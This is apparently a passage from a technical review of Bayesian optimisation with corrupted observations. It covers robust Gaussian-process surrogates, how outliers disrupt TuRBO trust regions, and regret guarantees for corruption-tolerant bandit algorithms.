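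The sparse approximation may have caused more error than the outliers did. In the clean tests by Altamirano and colleagues, an exact GP had errors of 0.19 on Boston, 0.03 on Energy and 0.02 on Yacht, while the sparse GP's errors here were 0.51, 0.41 and 0.67. The test designs may differ in other ways, but each dataset has fewer than 800 observations, which an exact GP can fit in seconds. A search with a few hundred evaluations therefore doesn't need RCaGP, which is intended for optimisation with thousands of evaluations, where Sinaga and colleagues also tested it.

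They also varied ε, the assumed share of outliers, from 1% to 50%. RCaGP had lower errors than the sparse RCGP at every setting and did best at 15%, somewhat above the 10% of the data they had corrupted. This may be because the datasets already contained some outliers, or because discounting a few correct but unusual values helps.

### Discounting every observation

Li and Luo also reduce the influence of the data, but their tempered posterior does this equally for all observations, by dividing each noise variance by a number α below 1. In the RCGP framework, this corresponds to a constant weight of σ√(α/2). Because the weight does not fall as values become more extreme, it cannot satisfy the condition for bounded influence.

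The next table compares the two methods at an isolated input, with α = 0.1 and c = 1.

| Recorded value | Standard GP | Tempered posterior | RCGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 2.97 | 2.73 | 2.73 |
| 10 | 9.90 | 9.09 | 4.98 |
| 100 | 99 | 91 | 0.99 |

At a recorded value of 3, the two methods give the same prediction because both use a noise variance of 0.1. Tempering offers almost no protection against larger errors, because the posterior influence function falls from 49.5c² to 4.5c², where c is here the size of the error, but still grows quadratically. Reducing the effect of an isolated recorded value of 10 to the RCGP level would require α to be about 0.01, which would also halve the influence of every isolated correct value.

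Tempering discounts correct neighbours along with the error, so they do less to offset it. When an erroneous value of 5 lies between two correct values of 0, the tempered posterior with α = 0.1 predicts 2.3, compared with 0.6 for RCGP and 3.9 for a standard GP.

Tempering makes more sense as a response to overconfidence, the problem Li and Luo designed it for. A surrogate may be too certain because its assumed noise is too small or its kernel does not suit the objective. Every observation then contributes to the overconfidence. A smaller α widens the predictions and makes the search explore more. Other methods increase exploration by adjusting the acquisition function or combining several models. Li and Luo present tempering as a complement to these methods because it changes how the surrogate is updated.

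Their theory covers generalised EI, a family of acquisition functions that includes ordinary EI and the probability of improvement, which scores a candidate by its chance of beating the incumbent. To their knowledge, it is the first regret analysis of tempered posteriors for these functions. They also provide a schedule for α based on prequential assessment, which judges a model by how well it predicts each new value before learning from it. A single corrupted value could make the model's predictions look very poor. If the schedule responded by lowering α, the surrogate would discount all its correct observations because of one error.

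## What happens to trust-region search such as TuRBO, and does a robust surrogate help?

Trust-region search evaluates only settings inside a box around the best one found so far. A falsely high measurement can move the box to a poor setting and keep it there until the search restarts, about 140 evaluations later in a problem with 20 inputs. A robust surrogate can prevent this only if the search uses its predictions to place the box. The only tests of robust surrogates in TuRBO with injected errors show at most a modest benefit.

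### How TuRBO works

*Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization* introduced TuRBO (trust region Bayesian optimisation) for problems with many inputs and thousands of evaluations. In such problems a global surrogate remains uncertain almost everywhere, so the search explores too much and neglects promising areas. TuRBO instead runs a series of local searches. With every input rescaled to run from 0 to 1, each local search works as follows:

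1. Evaluate an initial design and fit a Gaussian process (GP) to the standardised results.
2. Centre a box on the best setting so far, with a base side length L of 0.8.
3. Stretch the box along inputs with long length-scales and narrow it along inputs with short ones, keeping its volume at Lᵈ for d inputs.
4. Draw a function from the GP by Thompson sampling (TS), and evaluate the objective at the candidate in the box where the draw is highest. There are 100 candidates per input, up to a maximum of 5,000.
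5. Count a success if the result improves on the best setting, and a failure if it does not. A success resets the count of failures to zero, and a failure resets the count of successes.
6. Double L after three successes in a row, up to a maximum of 1.6. Halve it after d failures in a row.
7. Refit the GP, recentre the box and repeat from step 3. Once L falls below 2⁻⁷, or about 0.008, abandon the box and start a new local search with L back at 0.8.

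If TuRBO evaluates q settings in parallel, it halves the box after d/q failed batches, rounded up. A batch counts as a success if any of its results is an improvement.

TuRBO can also run several boxes at once, each with its own GP and counts. It then draws a function from each GP and evaluates the highest point across all the boxes.

### A false high captures the box

Suppose a problem has 20 inputs and is evaluated one setting at a time. The best correct value so far is 1, and a setting with a true value of 0.2 is recorded as 3. If the software compares recorded values, it counts this as a success, moves the trust region to that setting and resets the failure count to zero.

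Every correct evaluation below 3 now counts as a failure, including one that finds a true value of 2. The box halves after 20 failures. Seven halvings shrink it from 0.8 to below the minimum size, so the local search uses 140 evaluations closing in on a poor setting. The same sequence takes 84 evaluations with 12 inputs, 420 with 60 and 1,260 with 180.

The box also soon excludes the good setting at its old centre. When the box is first recentred on the false high, it still contains the old centre, because the false high lies inside the old box. After one halving, it contains the old centre only if the two points differ by less than a quarter of the original side length in every input. If the false high is a random point in the old box, the chance of this is one half per input, or about one in a million with 20 inputs.

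A false high does less harm late in a local search. If L is already 0.1, only four halvings remain, and the false centre is at most 0.05 from the correct one in each input (ignoring the stretching of the box). An error does the most harm in the initial design, where it determines where the whole local search takes place. If 1% of evaluations return a false high above every real value, 63% of initial designs with 100 points contain at least one false high.

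Large batches make false successes more common early on. At the same 1% rate, 39% of batches of 50 contain a false high. Once a false high is the recorded best, though, later ones count as successes only if they exceed it.

With several boxes, TuRBO fits each GP only to its own box's data, so an error in one box cannot distort the other surrogates. It can still divert evaluations from the other boxes, because TuRBO evaluates the point with the highest draw across all boxes. Draws from the affected GP reach about 3 near the false high, so nearly every evaluation goes to the affected box until its surrogate recovers or the box restarts.

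### False lows and the fitted length-scales

A false low does less damage to the box. It turns a real success into a failure, but the centre stays at a correct value and the next real improvement can still move it. If 10% of evaluations would be real improvements, the chance that the next 20 all fail, which halves the box, is 12%. If false lows turn a fifth of those improvements into failures, that chance rises to 19%. The chance of three successes in a row roughly halves, so the box also grows less often.

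As in any search with TS, the larger danger is that TuRBO avoids the area around the false low. TuRBO limits how long this lasts, because the local search eventually ends. Until then, the error stays in the model even if the box moves away from it, because TuRBO fits each GP to the box's entire history, including evaluations outside its current position, as *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization over High-Dimensional Search Spaces* (2021) points out.

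Errors in either direction can also change the shape of the box when the hyperparameters are refitted. TuRBO caps the fitted noise variance at 0.1 on the standardised scale, so noise alone cannot account for a large error, and the fit may shorten a length-scale instead. If it cuts one of 20 equal length-scales to a tenth, a box with L = 0.8 becomes 0.09 wide along that input and 0.90 wide along the others. The search then hardly varies that input, even though it may be important.

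### What a restart repairs

A restart ends an error's influence on the local search, because the new GP is fitted without the old data. But it also removes the correct evaluations from the model, and the new search starts somewhere else. In *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization*, 50 restarts on a rover-navigation problem with 60 inputs ended far apart, at solutions of varying quality. If an error pulls the trust region away from a good area, the next local search is therefore unlikely to return there.

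A restart also does nothing for the final recommendation if the software returns the highest value recorded in any local search.

Methods that keep data across restarts waste fewer observations, but they can also keep corrupted ones. *Large-Scale Bayesian Optimisation Using Uncertainty-Calibrated Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Trust Regions* (2026) keeps all earlier observations by combining the predictions of many GPs. A falsely high observation would therefore stay in the data after its trust region collapses, although the other GPs might dilute its effect.

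The risk is clearer in a method that uses past results to decide where to restart. Saroj, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Guided Trust-Region Bayesian Optimization (MG-TuRBO) for High Dimensions*, group past evaluations into clusters and restart from the best recorded point in the cluster with the highest score. Most of the score depends on how close a cluster's best value is to the best overall:

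score = 0.3 log(1 + 1/(n + 1)) + 0.7 exp(−g)

Here n is the number of evaluations in the cluster. The gap g is the difference between the overall best value and the cluster's best, divided by the standard deviation of the clusters' best values. The cluster with a false high has g = 0 and scores at least 0.7. The first term is at most 0.12 for any nonempty cluster, so another cluster can outscore it only if its best value is within about 0.2 standard deviations of the false high. When the error is large, no other cluster is that close, and each restart returns to the setting where the box has just collapsed.

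### Centring on the best predicted value

In the original paper, TuRBO centres its trust region on the setting with the best recorded value when observations are noise-free, and on the evaluated setting with the best posterior mean when they are noisy. Later descriptions often mention only the noise-free rule, and Saroj and colleagues centre the trust region on the best observation even though they describe their objective as noisy.

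Under the second rule, correct evaluations can move the box back only once they are close enough to the false high to affect the prediction there. Distances grow with the number of inputs, so points in a large box may have almost no effect on the surrogate's prediction at the box's centre. Tang and Paulson (2026), in *Rethinking Trust Region Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*, studied this effect with a length-scale of 0.5 on every input. With 40 or more inputs and a box side length of 0.4 or 0.8, TuRBO's GP treated evaluations as almost independent.

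The table uses the same length-scale for the example with 20 inputs, with TuRBO's Matérn kernel, a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. The second column shows how much of an error at the centre reaches the prediction at a typical point in the box. The third shows the predicted value at the point with the false high of 3, after 20 correct evaluations around it in different directions each return 0.2.

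| Side of the box | Share of the error at a typical point | Prediction at the false high after 20 correct evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12% | 2.97 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 2.89 |
| 0.2 | 81% | 2.51 |
| 0.1 | 94% | 1.52 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 0.70 |

At the starting size, the prediction is still 2.97 after 20 correct evaluations. It falls below the competing value of 1 only when the box's side has shrunk to 0.05, which takes about 100 evaluations in total. Each row excludes evaluations from earlier, larger boxes, so the switch may come somewhat sooner. The centre then returns to the good setting, but the box is only a sixteenth of its original width. This is still better than a restart, which takes 140 evaluations and loses the good region altogether.

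Longer length-scales would speed up the recovery. Tang and Paulson recommend a prior that scales them with L√d, to stop the GP from treating points as independent in large boxes or as nearly identical in small ones. At the median of that prior, 20 correct evaluations would lower the prediction at the false high to about 0.44 even in the largest box. However, an error this large also strongly favours shorter length-scales when the GP is fitted. Tang and Paulson's method beat standard TuRBO in tests with 50, 60 and 100 inputs, but they injected no errors.

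A robust surrogate can keep an outlier from moving the box if the surrogate's posterior mean sets the centre. In a large box with 20 inputs, a new evaluation is close to the isolated case from earlier sections. There, the robust conjugate GP (RCGP) and Student-t noise barely lowered the prediction at a false high of 3, so the box would still move away from the point with the correct value of 1. Relevance pursuit lowered the prediction to 0.33, so the box would stay. The box would also stay if the 3 were real, until further evaluations nearby supported that value.

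The success and failure counts need the same protection. If the software measures success against the best recorded value, a falsely high observation makes later improvements count as failures, whichever surrogate is used. The trust region then stays in the right place but shrinks too early.

Repeating an evaluation before moving the centre avoids most of these problems. A repeat uses one evaluation, while a false centre can waste 140. On those figures, checking every apparent success is worthwhile if more than about 0.7% of them are false, unless the fault recurs at the same setting.

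### RCaGP in optimisation

Sinaga and colleagues ran the most direct tests of robust surrogates in TuRBO, as part of a larger set of optimisation experiments with RCaGP. RCaGP combines robust weights with extra variance for approximation error. They compared it with an ordinary sparse GP, a sparse RCGP (robust weights only) and a computation-aware GP (extra variance only).

The four tasks were the Hartmann function (6 inputs), a lunar-landing controller (12 inputs), a rover route (60 inputs) and a regression problem on DNA data (180 inputs). Each search started from 250 random points and ran for thousands of evaluations. As in the earlier TS tests, there were 20 repetitions and a 25% rate of false highs. The plots show the best true value found, so they measure the search and not the final recommendation.

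| Search method | Tasks | Result for RCaGP |
|---|---|---|
| EI, surrogate and next input chosen jointly | All four | Clearly best on DNA, first or level with the computation-aware GP on the rest |
| EI, inducing points chosen separately | All four | Best on DNA, similar to the computation-aware GP on the rest, slightly behind the sparse RCGP on Hartmann |
| TS | Hartmann, lunar, rover | No significant difference between surrogates |
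| TuRBO with EI | Lunar, rover, DNA | Strong on average, and the only surrogate never significantly last |
| EI without outliers, chosen jointly | Hartmann, lunar | Clear advantage on Hartmann, level on lunar |

In these results, RCaGP was rarely worse than the alternatives and sometimes better, which is weaker than the "consistent superiority" Sinaga and colleagues describe. Its two clearest wins under corruption were on the DNA task. Under TS it tied with the others, and under TuRBO the main claim is that it avoided last place.

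The evidence that robust weights caused the gains is weaker still. With expected improvement (EI), adding the weights to the computation-aware GP made little difference on three of the four tasks. Adding them to the ordinary sparse GP made no difference in the joint version. RCaGP also had a clear advantage on Hartmann when there were no outliers, so resistance to outliers cannot be the only reason for its success. The weights may have contributed to the DNA result, but that task had no run without outliers for comparison.

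The small differences may be partly due to how the joint version of EI handles the incumbent. It measures improvement over the best recorded value, f⁺, so a falsely high observation can inflate the incumbent whatever the surrogate predicts. But it also replaces the usual improvement, max(f − f⁺, 0), with log(1 + exp(f − f⁺)), which never reaches zero. Suppose the incumbent is too high, and two candidates with little predictive uncertainty are 2 and 1.5 below it. Ordinary EI is almost zero for both, while the smooth version gives them 0.13 and 0.20, so the search still prefers the better one. This may have protected all four surrogates from an inflated incumbent and so reduced the benefit of the robust weights.

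TuRBO improved the results for every surrogate on the rover and DNA tasks. On the lunar task, all four surrogates did worse with it, and Sinaga and colleagues suggest that outliers may have kept TuRBO from finding the optimum. The original TuRBO tests fit that explanation. They used the same controller without injected errors, and TuRBO found the best controllers of any method in 1,500 evaluations.

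But those tests used TS and exact formulas for the GP, while Sinaga and colleagues used EI and approximate surrogates. Without a TuRBO run on clean data in their setup, we can't tell whether the cause is the outliers, the approximation or the change of acquisition function. TuRBO also still helped on the other two tasks at the same contamination rate.

The errors in these experiments were all false highs of moderate size, so the results do not show how a robust surrogate handles typing errors or failed training runs in a trust region. They also do not show how much of the damage came from the outliers' effect on the trust region itself, because every surrogate faced the same outliers and no experiment varied the rule for choosing the region's centre.

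### Tests with ordinary noise

Most other evidence on trust regions and unreliable data concerns ordinary noise, which TuRBO handles well. On a noisy robot-pushing task with 14 inputs, *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization* reports a mean reward of about 9.4 after 2,000 evaluations, while an earlier method reached a median of 8.3 after 30,000. Saroj and colleagues tuned a traffic simulator with 14 inputs, scoring each setting from a single simulation. After 100 evaluations, TuRBO with Thompson sampling had a median misfit to real traffic counts of 1.01, compared with 1.37 for a global search with Thompson sampling and 1.06 for the version that remembers past clusters.

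These results do not apply to corrupted observations. Ordinary noise can also cause a false success, but the recorded value is then only slightly too high, so the next substantial improvement still moves the trust region. After a typing error, the recorded value may be so high that no real improvement ever exceeds it.

The name of NOSTRA, the Noisy and Sparse Data Trust Region-based Optimization Algorithm, suggests a closer match. Ghasemzadeh and van Beek (2025), in *NOSTRA*, designed it for experiments with several conflicting objectives, such as strength and weight. The aim is to find the Pareto frontier, the set of designs that nobody can improve on one objective without making another worse. NOSTRA differs from TuRBO in both its surrogate and its regions:

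- It puts a prior on the GP's noise level and smoothness, because a few noisy observations may fit many different combinations equally well. Engineers often know roughly how noisy their equipment is.
- It draws many possible outcomes from the GPs and estimates how often each candidate design lies on the Pareto frontier. It then groups designs with similar probabilities and favours the groups where the average is highest.

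NOSTRA has no centre that could move to a falsely high observation and doesn't count successes, so it avoids TuRBO's main failure. But a corrupted observation still affects the GPs and changes which designs look likely to be on the frontier. A prior that favours low noise could make this worse, because the model would fit more of the error as part of the objective.

Ghasemzadeh and van Beek write that prior knowledge reduces the influence of outliers, but they tested their trust-region method, NOSTRA, only with zero-mean Gaussian noise. The two test problems had two inputs each, and the searches began with four points. When the noise standard deviation was 5% of each objective's range, NOSTRA did better than the same acquisition function without trust regions. At 20%, its progress fluctuated widely, especially early on, as the noisy data kept shifting the promising regions.

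Their measure of progress would also be unreliable with corrupted data. They score each search by its expected hypervolume improvement, which extends EI to several objectives. They treat a lower score as better because the model then predicts little further gain. A falsely high observation also lowers this score, as it lowered EI in the earlier example, so the error would look like rapid progress.

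Cheng and colleagues also combined TuRBO with an outlier filter in their protein-design study, but injected no errors. None of these studies ran TuRBO both with and without known errors or compared the two rules for centring the box.

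## What has been proved about optimisation under corruption?

Several algorithms provably keep approaching the optimum while an adversary corrupts some of their observations. Most use the upper confidence bound (UCB) or a close variant. Each proof assumes a limit on the corruption, usually on its total size or the number of corrupted evaluations. The known guarantees for expected improvement (EI) and Thompson sampling (TS) with a Gaussian process (GP) mainly assume ordinary noise.

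### What a regret guarantee says

A regret guarantee is an upper limit on the cumulative regret R_T that holds with high probability for every objective in some class. For GP-UCB, the standard UCB search with a GP surrogate, the limit without corruption is

R_T = O(β_T √(γ_T T))

The O means "at most a constant times" for large T, and β_T is the weight that UCB gives to uncertainty. The maximum information gain γ_T is

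γ_T = max ½ log det(I + K/λ)

where the maximum is over all choices of T inputs, K is their kernel matrix and λ is the noise variance that the surrogate assumes. It measures how much T well-placed evaluations could reveal about f. With a prior variance of 1 and λ = 0.01, one evaluation has a gain of 2.3. Two evaluations far apart have a gain of 4.6, but two at the same input have only 2.7. For the squared-exponential kernel, new evaluations soon overlap with old ones, so γ_T grows only like a power of log T. For the rougher Matérn kernel it grows like T^(d/(2ν+d)), where d is the number of inputs and ν sets the smoothness.

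Sublinear regret growth guarantees that the search eventually finds good settings. If R_T is at most 10√T, the average regret per evaluation is at most 1 after 100 evaluations and at most 0.1 after 10,000. At least one evaluated setting must be as good as that average. If regret grows linearly, the search may keep choosing poor settings forever.

The guarantee applies to the long run and its constants can be large, so it implies little about a search with 50 evaluations. The proofs also fix the kernel's hyperparameters in advance, so they don't cover the damage an outlier does when the optimiser refits them. Many of them assume that f lies in the space of smooth functions defined by the kernel and that f's norm, a measure of roughness, is below a known number B.

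### A known limit on total corruption

The first guarantee for GPs, in *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, assumes that the sizes of all the errors add up to at most a known number C. It rests on a bound for the shift in the posterior mean. However the adversary spreads the errors, the corrupted mean differs from the clean one by at most

C s(x) / √λ

where s(x) is the posterior standard deviation. UCB can therefore allow for corruption by raising its weight on uncertainty from β to β + C/√λ. The true function then stays inside the widened confidence bounds, and the usual regret proof goes through.

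The bound is almost exact at a corrupted input and very loose elsewhere. In the shared example, with λ = 0.01 and a single error of 5, the shift at the corrupted input is 4.95 and the bound is 4.98. One length-scale away, the shift is 3.0 and the bound is 40.

Widening the bounds makes the search explore almost everywhere before it returns to a good input. With an ordinary β of 2 and C = 5, the weight on uncertainty rises to 52. An unexplored input then scores 52, while an input with a correctly recorded value of 1 scores 6.2. The theorem uses λ = 1, which treats the data as much noisier than they are but reduces the weight to 7.

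Corruption adds a term of order C√(γ_T T) to the regret. For the squared-exponential kernel, regret stays sublinear if C grows more slowly than √T, up to logarithmic factors. The paper also argues that no algorithm can avoid a linear dependence on C. An adversary that can lower each recorded value by 1 can make the best setting look ordinary for about C evaluations, during which no algorithm can identify it as the best.

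This algorithm performs worse than it could even without corruption, because C is built into its formula in advance. A second algorithm in the same paper, Fast-Slow GP-UCB, reduces this loss by running two searches side by side. Each evaluation goes to a slow, robust search with probability 1/C, and otherwise to a fast search with narrow confidence bounds. The adversary knows this probability but must choose its corruption before the draw, so on average the slow search receives a total corruption of at most about 1.

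### Repeating evaluations in phases

In the 2020 bound, C multiplies √T. Bogunovic, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits*, separate the two by making the search repeat itself. Their algorithm works in phases, each planned to be about twice as long as the last:

1. Among the settings still under consideration, pick those where the surrogate is most uncertain. Update the uncertainty only occasionally, so that the list contains few distinct settings.
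2. Evaluate each setting on the list many times and average the results.
3. Fit a GP to the averages from this phase alone.
4. Drop every setting whose upper confidence bound is below the highest lower confidence bound, after widening both to allow for C.

Averaging repeated evaluations of a setting makes its estimated value harder to corrupt. With 50 evaluations, an error of 5 in one result shifts the average by only 0.1.

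The corruption term falls to C γ_T^(3/2) and is now added to the ordinary regret instead of multiplying it. For the squared-exponential kernel, the regret bound stays sublinear even if C grows almost as fast as T. Bogunovic and colleagues show that this bound is close to the best possible for that kernel.

The improvement is less certain for realistic budgets. The new term is smaller than the old one only when γ_T is below √T, which is 100 for 10,000 evaluations. With the squared-exponential kernel, γ_T grows like (log T)^d, and with three inputs (log T)³ is about 780 at that budget. These rates leave out constants, so they don't show exactly when the newer algorithm becomes better than the older one.

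The experiments used two objectives, each with 100 candidate settings, and ran 50,000 evaluations with a total corruption of 50 or 100. Both robust algorithms withstood all five kinds of attack, but the 2020 algorithm generally had lower regret despite its weaker guarantee. The researchers found the widening prescribed by the theory too cautious for both algorithms and scaled it down. An engineer with 100 evaluations could not follow the phased scheme, since it would use most of them to repeat settings.

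The bounds also depend on the kernel. For the Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 and six inputs, the ordinary part of the 2020 bound grows faster than T, so the bound gives no guarantee. The corruption term in the 2022 bound is C T^0.82, which stays below T only if C grows more slowly than T^0.18, and T^0.18 is only about 5 at 10,000 evaluations.

### Small corruptions that steer the search

In those experiments, a total corruption of 50 over 50,000 evaluations, an average of 0.001 per evaluation, gave ordinary GP-UCB linear regret under four of the five attacks on one objective.

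Han and Scarlett (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Gaussian Process Bandits*, explain how a little corruption can do so much damage. Their attacker picks a target region and lowers the values recorded outside it until the best apparent setting lies inside. GP-UCB soon concentrates its evaluations in that region, where the attacker does not need to change the values. The total corruption is therefore at most the largest change to a single value times the number of evaluations GP-UCB makes before it settles there.

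For smooth enough objectives, that number grows much more slowly than T. Attacking an efficient optimiser needs even less corruption, because it evaluates fewer settings that look poor. Han and Scarlett prove that their conditions are sufficient for an attack to succeed, and note that some of them are not always necessary.

The attacker in these proofs sees each choice before altering the result, whereas a random sensor fault doesn't depend on the choice. But a systematic fault can have the same effect as an attack. If every large neural network times out and records a low accuracy, the optimiser soon stops trying large networks, so the total corruption stays small.

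### Comparing pairs of points

Some errors affect every evaluation by about the same amount, such as when a sensor drifts or someone recalibrates it. Their total size grows with T, so a limit on total corruption is useless. Kirschner and Krause (2021), in *Bias-Robust Bayesian Optimization via Dueling Bandits*, handle such errors by learning only differences between settings. They write each observation as

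yₜ = f(xₜ) + bₜ + εₜ

where the bias bₜ may change over time but cannot depend on the current input.

The simplest scheme evaluates two settings in random order and subtracts one result from the other. If the true values are 0.8 and 0.6 and the bias is 10 both times, the readings are 10.8 and 10.6, and the difference is the correct 0.2. If the bias changes between the two readings, the random order makes the error equally likely to favour either setting, so it averages out. This works only if the biases are set before the optimiser chooses the pair.

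A second scheme needs only one evaluation. It picks one of the two settings at random, doubles the reading, and reverses the sign if it picked the second. In the example this gives 21.6 or −21.2, which average 0.2, but the standard deviation is 21.4, so the scheme needs many comparisons. The two-evaluation scheme depends only on how much the bias changes from one reading to the next, and it works even if a steady drift makes the bias grow without limit.

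The optimiser chooses the pairs by comparing its current best guess with a challenger, weighing the estimated regret against the expected information gain. Kirschner and Krause prove a sublinear regret bound of the same order in T as that of standard GP-UCB, multiplied by a known limit on the bias or on its change. They tested the one-evaluation and two-evaluation schemes on a two-input function with 50 repetitions. Under a drift that grew without limit, GP-UCB and the one-evaluation scheme had linear regret, while the two-evaluation scheme was unaffected. When the bias came from a simulated recalibration, GP-UCB did as well as the two-evaluation scheme.

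The assumption that corruption does not depend on the input excludes many common faults. For example, if timeouts happen mostly with large networks, subtraction would not remove the error they cause.

### One huge error

A single typing error, such as the earlier 87 in place of 0.87, would force C, the limit on total corruption, to be at least 86. This widens the bounds so much that the search is close to pure exploration.

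Clipping is a simple remedy when the range of the objective is known. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026), which studies problems where the payoff is a linear function of the chosen option, notes that if clean observations lie between −2 and 2, clipping every recorded value to that range limits the effect of any error to 4. Similarly, if an accuracy of 0.87 is recorded as 87, clipping it to 1 reduces the error from 86.13 to 0.13. The objection therefore matters most when the range is unknown.

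The user also has to choose C, and the guarantee weakens if the value is too high and no longer holds if it is too low. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) cites a 2022 result about algorithms that don't know C. If such an algorithm has regret of order √T on clean linear problems, an adversary can force it into linear regret with a total corruption that is also of order √T. An algorithm that knew C could still keep its regret sublinear at that level of corruption. An algorithm can sometimes do without C against a weaker adversary, such as one that acts before seeing the algorithm's choice.

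### RCGP-UCB limits the number of errors

Ezzerg and colleagues presented RCGP-UCB at ICML 2026. Their analysis assumes a limited number of corrupted evaluations, T_c, but lets each error be arbitrarily large. The adversary sees each chosen input before deciding whether to corrupt the result. The surrogate is the robust conjugate GP (RCGP) with the plateau weight, which gives full weight to values within a distance L of a centre and less weight to values further away.

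In the fixed-centre version, the centre is always 0. L is a known bound on |f| plus a high-probability bound on the noise, so all clean observations almost certainly lie on the plateau. The surrogate then treats them exactly as a standard GP would, and the proof only has to control the corrupted ones. It does so in three steps:

1. The corrupted observations shift the posterior mean by at most C_w √T_c times s_clean(x). Here C_w is a constant that grows with L, and s_clean(x) is the standard deviation from a GP fitted to the clean observations alone.
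2. The optimiser doesn't know which observations are clean, so it can't compute s_clean(x). The proof replaces it with RCGP's own standard deviation times a factor Ψ(T_c), which grows in proportion to T_c.
3. UCB uses the resulting wider bounds, and the usual regret argument follows.

The regret is then at most of order

Ψ(T_c) (1 + √T_c) β_T √(T (γ_T + T_c))

apart from logarithmic factors. Without corruption, this is the same as the bound for GP-UCB. For the squared-exponential kernel it grows like T_c² √T, so regret is sublinear if T_c grows more slowly than T^(1/4).

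Centring on 0 is inefficient if the objective is far from 0, because the plateau must then be very wide. The adaptive version therefore runs two surrogates. An anchor model keeps the fixed centre, and a second model, which chooses the inputs, centres its plateau on the anchor's predictions. Corrupted values can shift those predictions, so the proof requires a second plateau wide enough for the largest possible shift. The bound becomes T_c^(7/2) √T, which is sublinear only if T_c grows more slowly than T^(1/7).

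The first version of the paper claimed T^(1/2) and T^(1/3), or about 100 and 22 corruptions at T = 10,000. Those rates would hold if the optimiser could observe s_clean(x). The next table gives the values of the proved rates at 10,000 evaluations. "Random f" means a draw from the GP prior, and "fixed f" means any function in the kernel's smooth function space with a known norm.

| Kernel and objective | Fixed centre | Adaptive centre |
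|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | 10 | 4 |
| Matérn (ν = 5/2), 2 inputs, random f | 9 | 3 |
| Matérn (ν = 5/2), 2 inputs, fixed f | 4 | 2 |
| Matérn (ν = 5/2), 6 inputs, random f | 4 | 2 |
| Matérn (ν = 5/2), 6 inputs, fixed f | No guarantee | No guarantee |

These numbers only indicate scale, because the theorems describe growth rates and do not guarantee that a search will still work with exactly 10 errors. With T_c = 10 and T = 10,000, T_c² √T is already 10,000, the same as T.

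The constants weaken the bounds further. With f between −3 and 3, three corrupted evaluations, c = 1 in the plateau weight, and all other values taken from the shared example, Ψ is about 300. The theoretical weight on uncertainty is then about 35,000, compared with 2 in an ordinary UCB search.

Clipping gives a better guarantee from the same information. The fixed-centre version already requires a known L, so the optimiser could clip every value to the range from −L to L and use the 2020 algorithm. Each corrupted value would then be wrong by at most 2L, so the total corruption would be at most 2L T_c. For the squared-exponential kernel, regret would be sublinear if the number of corrupted values grew more slowly than √T, which is 100 at T = 10,000. With the numbers above, the weight on uncertainty would be about 210. RCGP may still do better in practice, because it gives almost no weight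 to a value of 1,000, while clipping turns it into a plausible value at the edge of the range.

All these counts grow more slowly than T, but at a constant contamination rate the number of corrupted evaluations grows in proportion to T. If 5% of evaluations fail, T_c is 0.05T, and the bound eventually exceeds T for both versions of RCGP-UCB. Total corruption also eventually exceeds the limits on it, unless the errors shrink over time. Random faults at a constant rate may well be harmless in the long run, but a proof would have to use their randomness instead of assuming the worst case.

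### How RCGP-UCB performed

Ezzerg and colleagues compared both versions with GP-UCB, a Student-t process with UCB, and the 2018 filter by Martinez-Cantin and colleagues, which removes suspected outliers before fitting a standard GP. They ran each test with 10 random seeds and started every search from a few clean evaluations.

| Test | Inputs | Corrupted evaluations | Recorded value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
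| Forrester function | 1 | About 5 of 100 | Low near the optimum, high far from it | GP-UCB worst, adaptive RCGP-UCB and the filter both good |
| Image classifier on CIFAR-10 | 2 | About 5 of 140 | −2 | RCGP-UCB and the filter better than GP-UCB |
| Lunar Lander controller | 36 | About 7 of 300 | −1,000 | RCGP-UCB better than GP-UCB, the filter and Student-t process worse |

The Forrester function is a standard one-input test problem. Its adversary knew the true optimum and used its corruptions as early as possible, before the surrogate had enough data to contradict them. In some runs with extremely large errors, the filter beat the adaptive version. The researchers explain that the filter gives an extreme value no weight at all, while RCGP always leaves it a little. (The main text describes 100 evaluations for this test, but the appendix lists 30.)

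Without corruption, both versions of RCGP-UCB matched GP-UCB on the Forrester function, as the theory predicts. The filter and the Student-t process did slightly worse. The researchers say the filter did worse because it mistakenly removed correct values.

The CIFAR-10 test tuned the learning rate and weight decay of an image classifier, training it for four passes through the data at each setting. Each simulated crash returned an accuracy of −2. GP-UCB became too cautious and avoided good regions where crashes had occurred. Accuracy can't be negative, so a simple range check would have caught every crash. The test therefore shows the harm that placeholder values do, but not how well RCGP-UCB handles believable errors.

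The Lunar Lander test tuned a 36-parameter controller for a simulated spacecraft, averaging the reward over four landings. None of the algorithms had converged after 300 evaluations, so the result reflects only early progress. The filter performed worse than even plain GP-UCB, which does nothing to handle outliers. The researchers suggest that the filter misclassified many correct values as outliers because there were so many inputs. They had replaced the filter's original Laplace approximation with a variational one, which they found more stable, so the test did not use exactly the 2018 method.

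The theorems do not cover these experiments, because the number of corruptions grew like T^(1/3), faster than either proved rate, and the searches fitted their hyperparameters during the run. They also estimated T_c from the number of values outside the plateau. Setting T_c to 0 also worked well, which suggests that the robust surrogate mattered more than the widened bounds.

The tested algorithms also used RCGP's own standard deviation instead of s_clean(x), without the factor Ψ. Ezzerg and colleagues justify this by saying that RCGP's variance is at least as large as that of a GP fitted to a subset of the data. But their proof shows that RCGP's variance is no larger than that of a GP fitted to the clean subset, because adding observations, even corrupted ones, can only lower the variance. The tested algorithms are therefore less cautious than the theory requires.

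The contamination rates were about 2% to 5%, compared with 10% to 25% in most of the optimisation tests in earlier sections. The good results may not hold at the higher rates.

### Thompson sampling and expected improvement

The clearest corruption guarantee for TS covers a finite list of N options whose results reveal nothing about one another. It applies to the bonus method of Xu and colleagues, which assumes a corruption limit C̄. If the true total is within that limit, the expected regret is at most of order

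√(N T log N) + N C̄ + N

A learner who does not know the total corruption can set C̄ to √(T log N / N). With N = 5 options and T = 5,000 rounds, this is about 40, which is above the total of 25 in the paper's simulations. The paper also extends the approach to options with linear payoffs by giving less weight to observations that would otherwise influence the estimate most.

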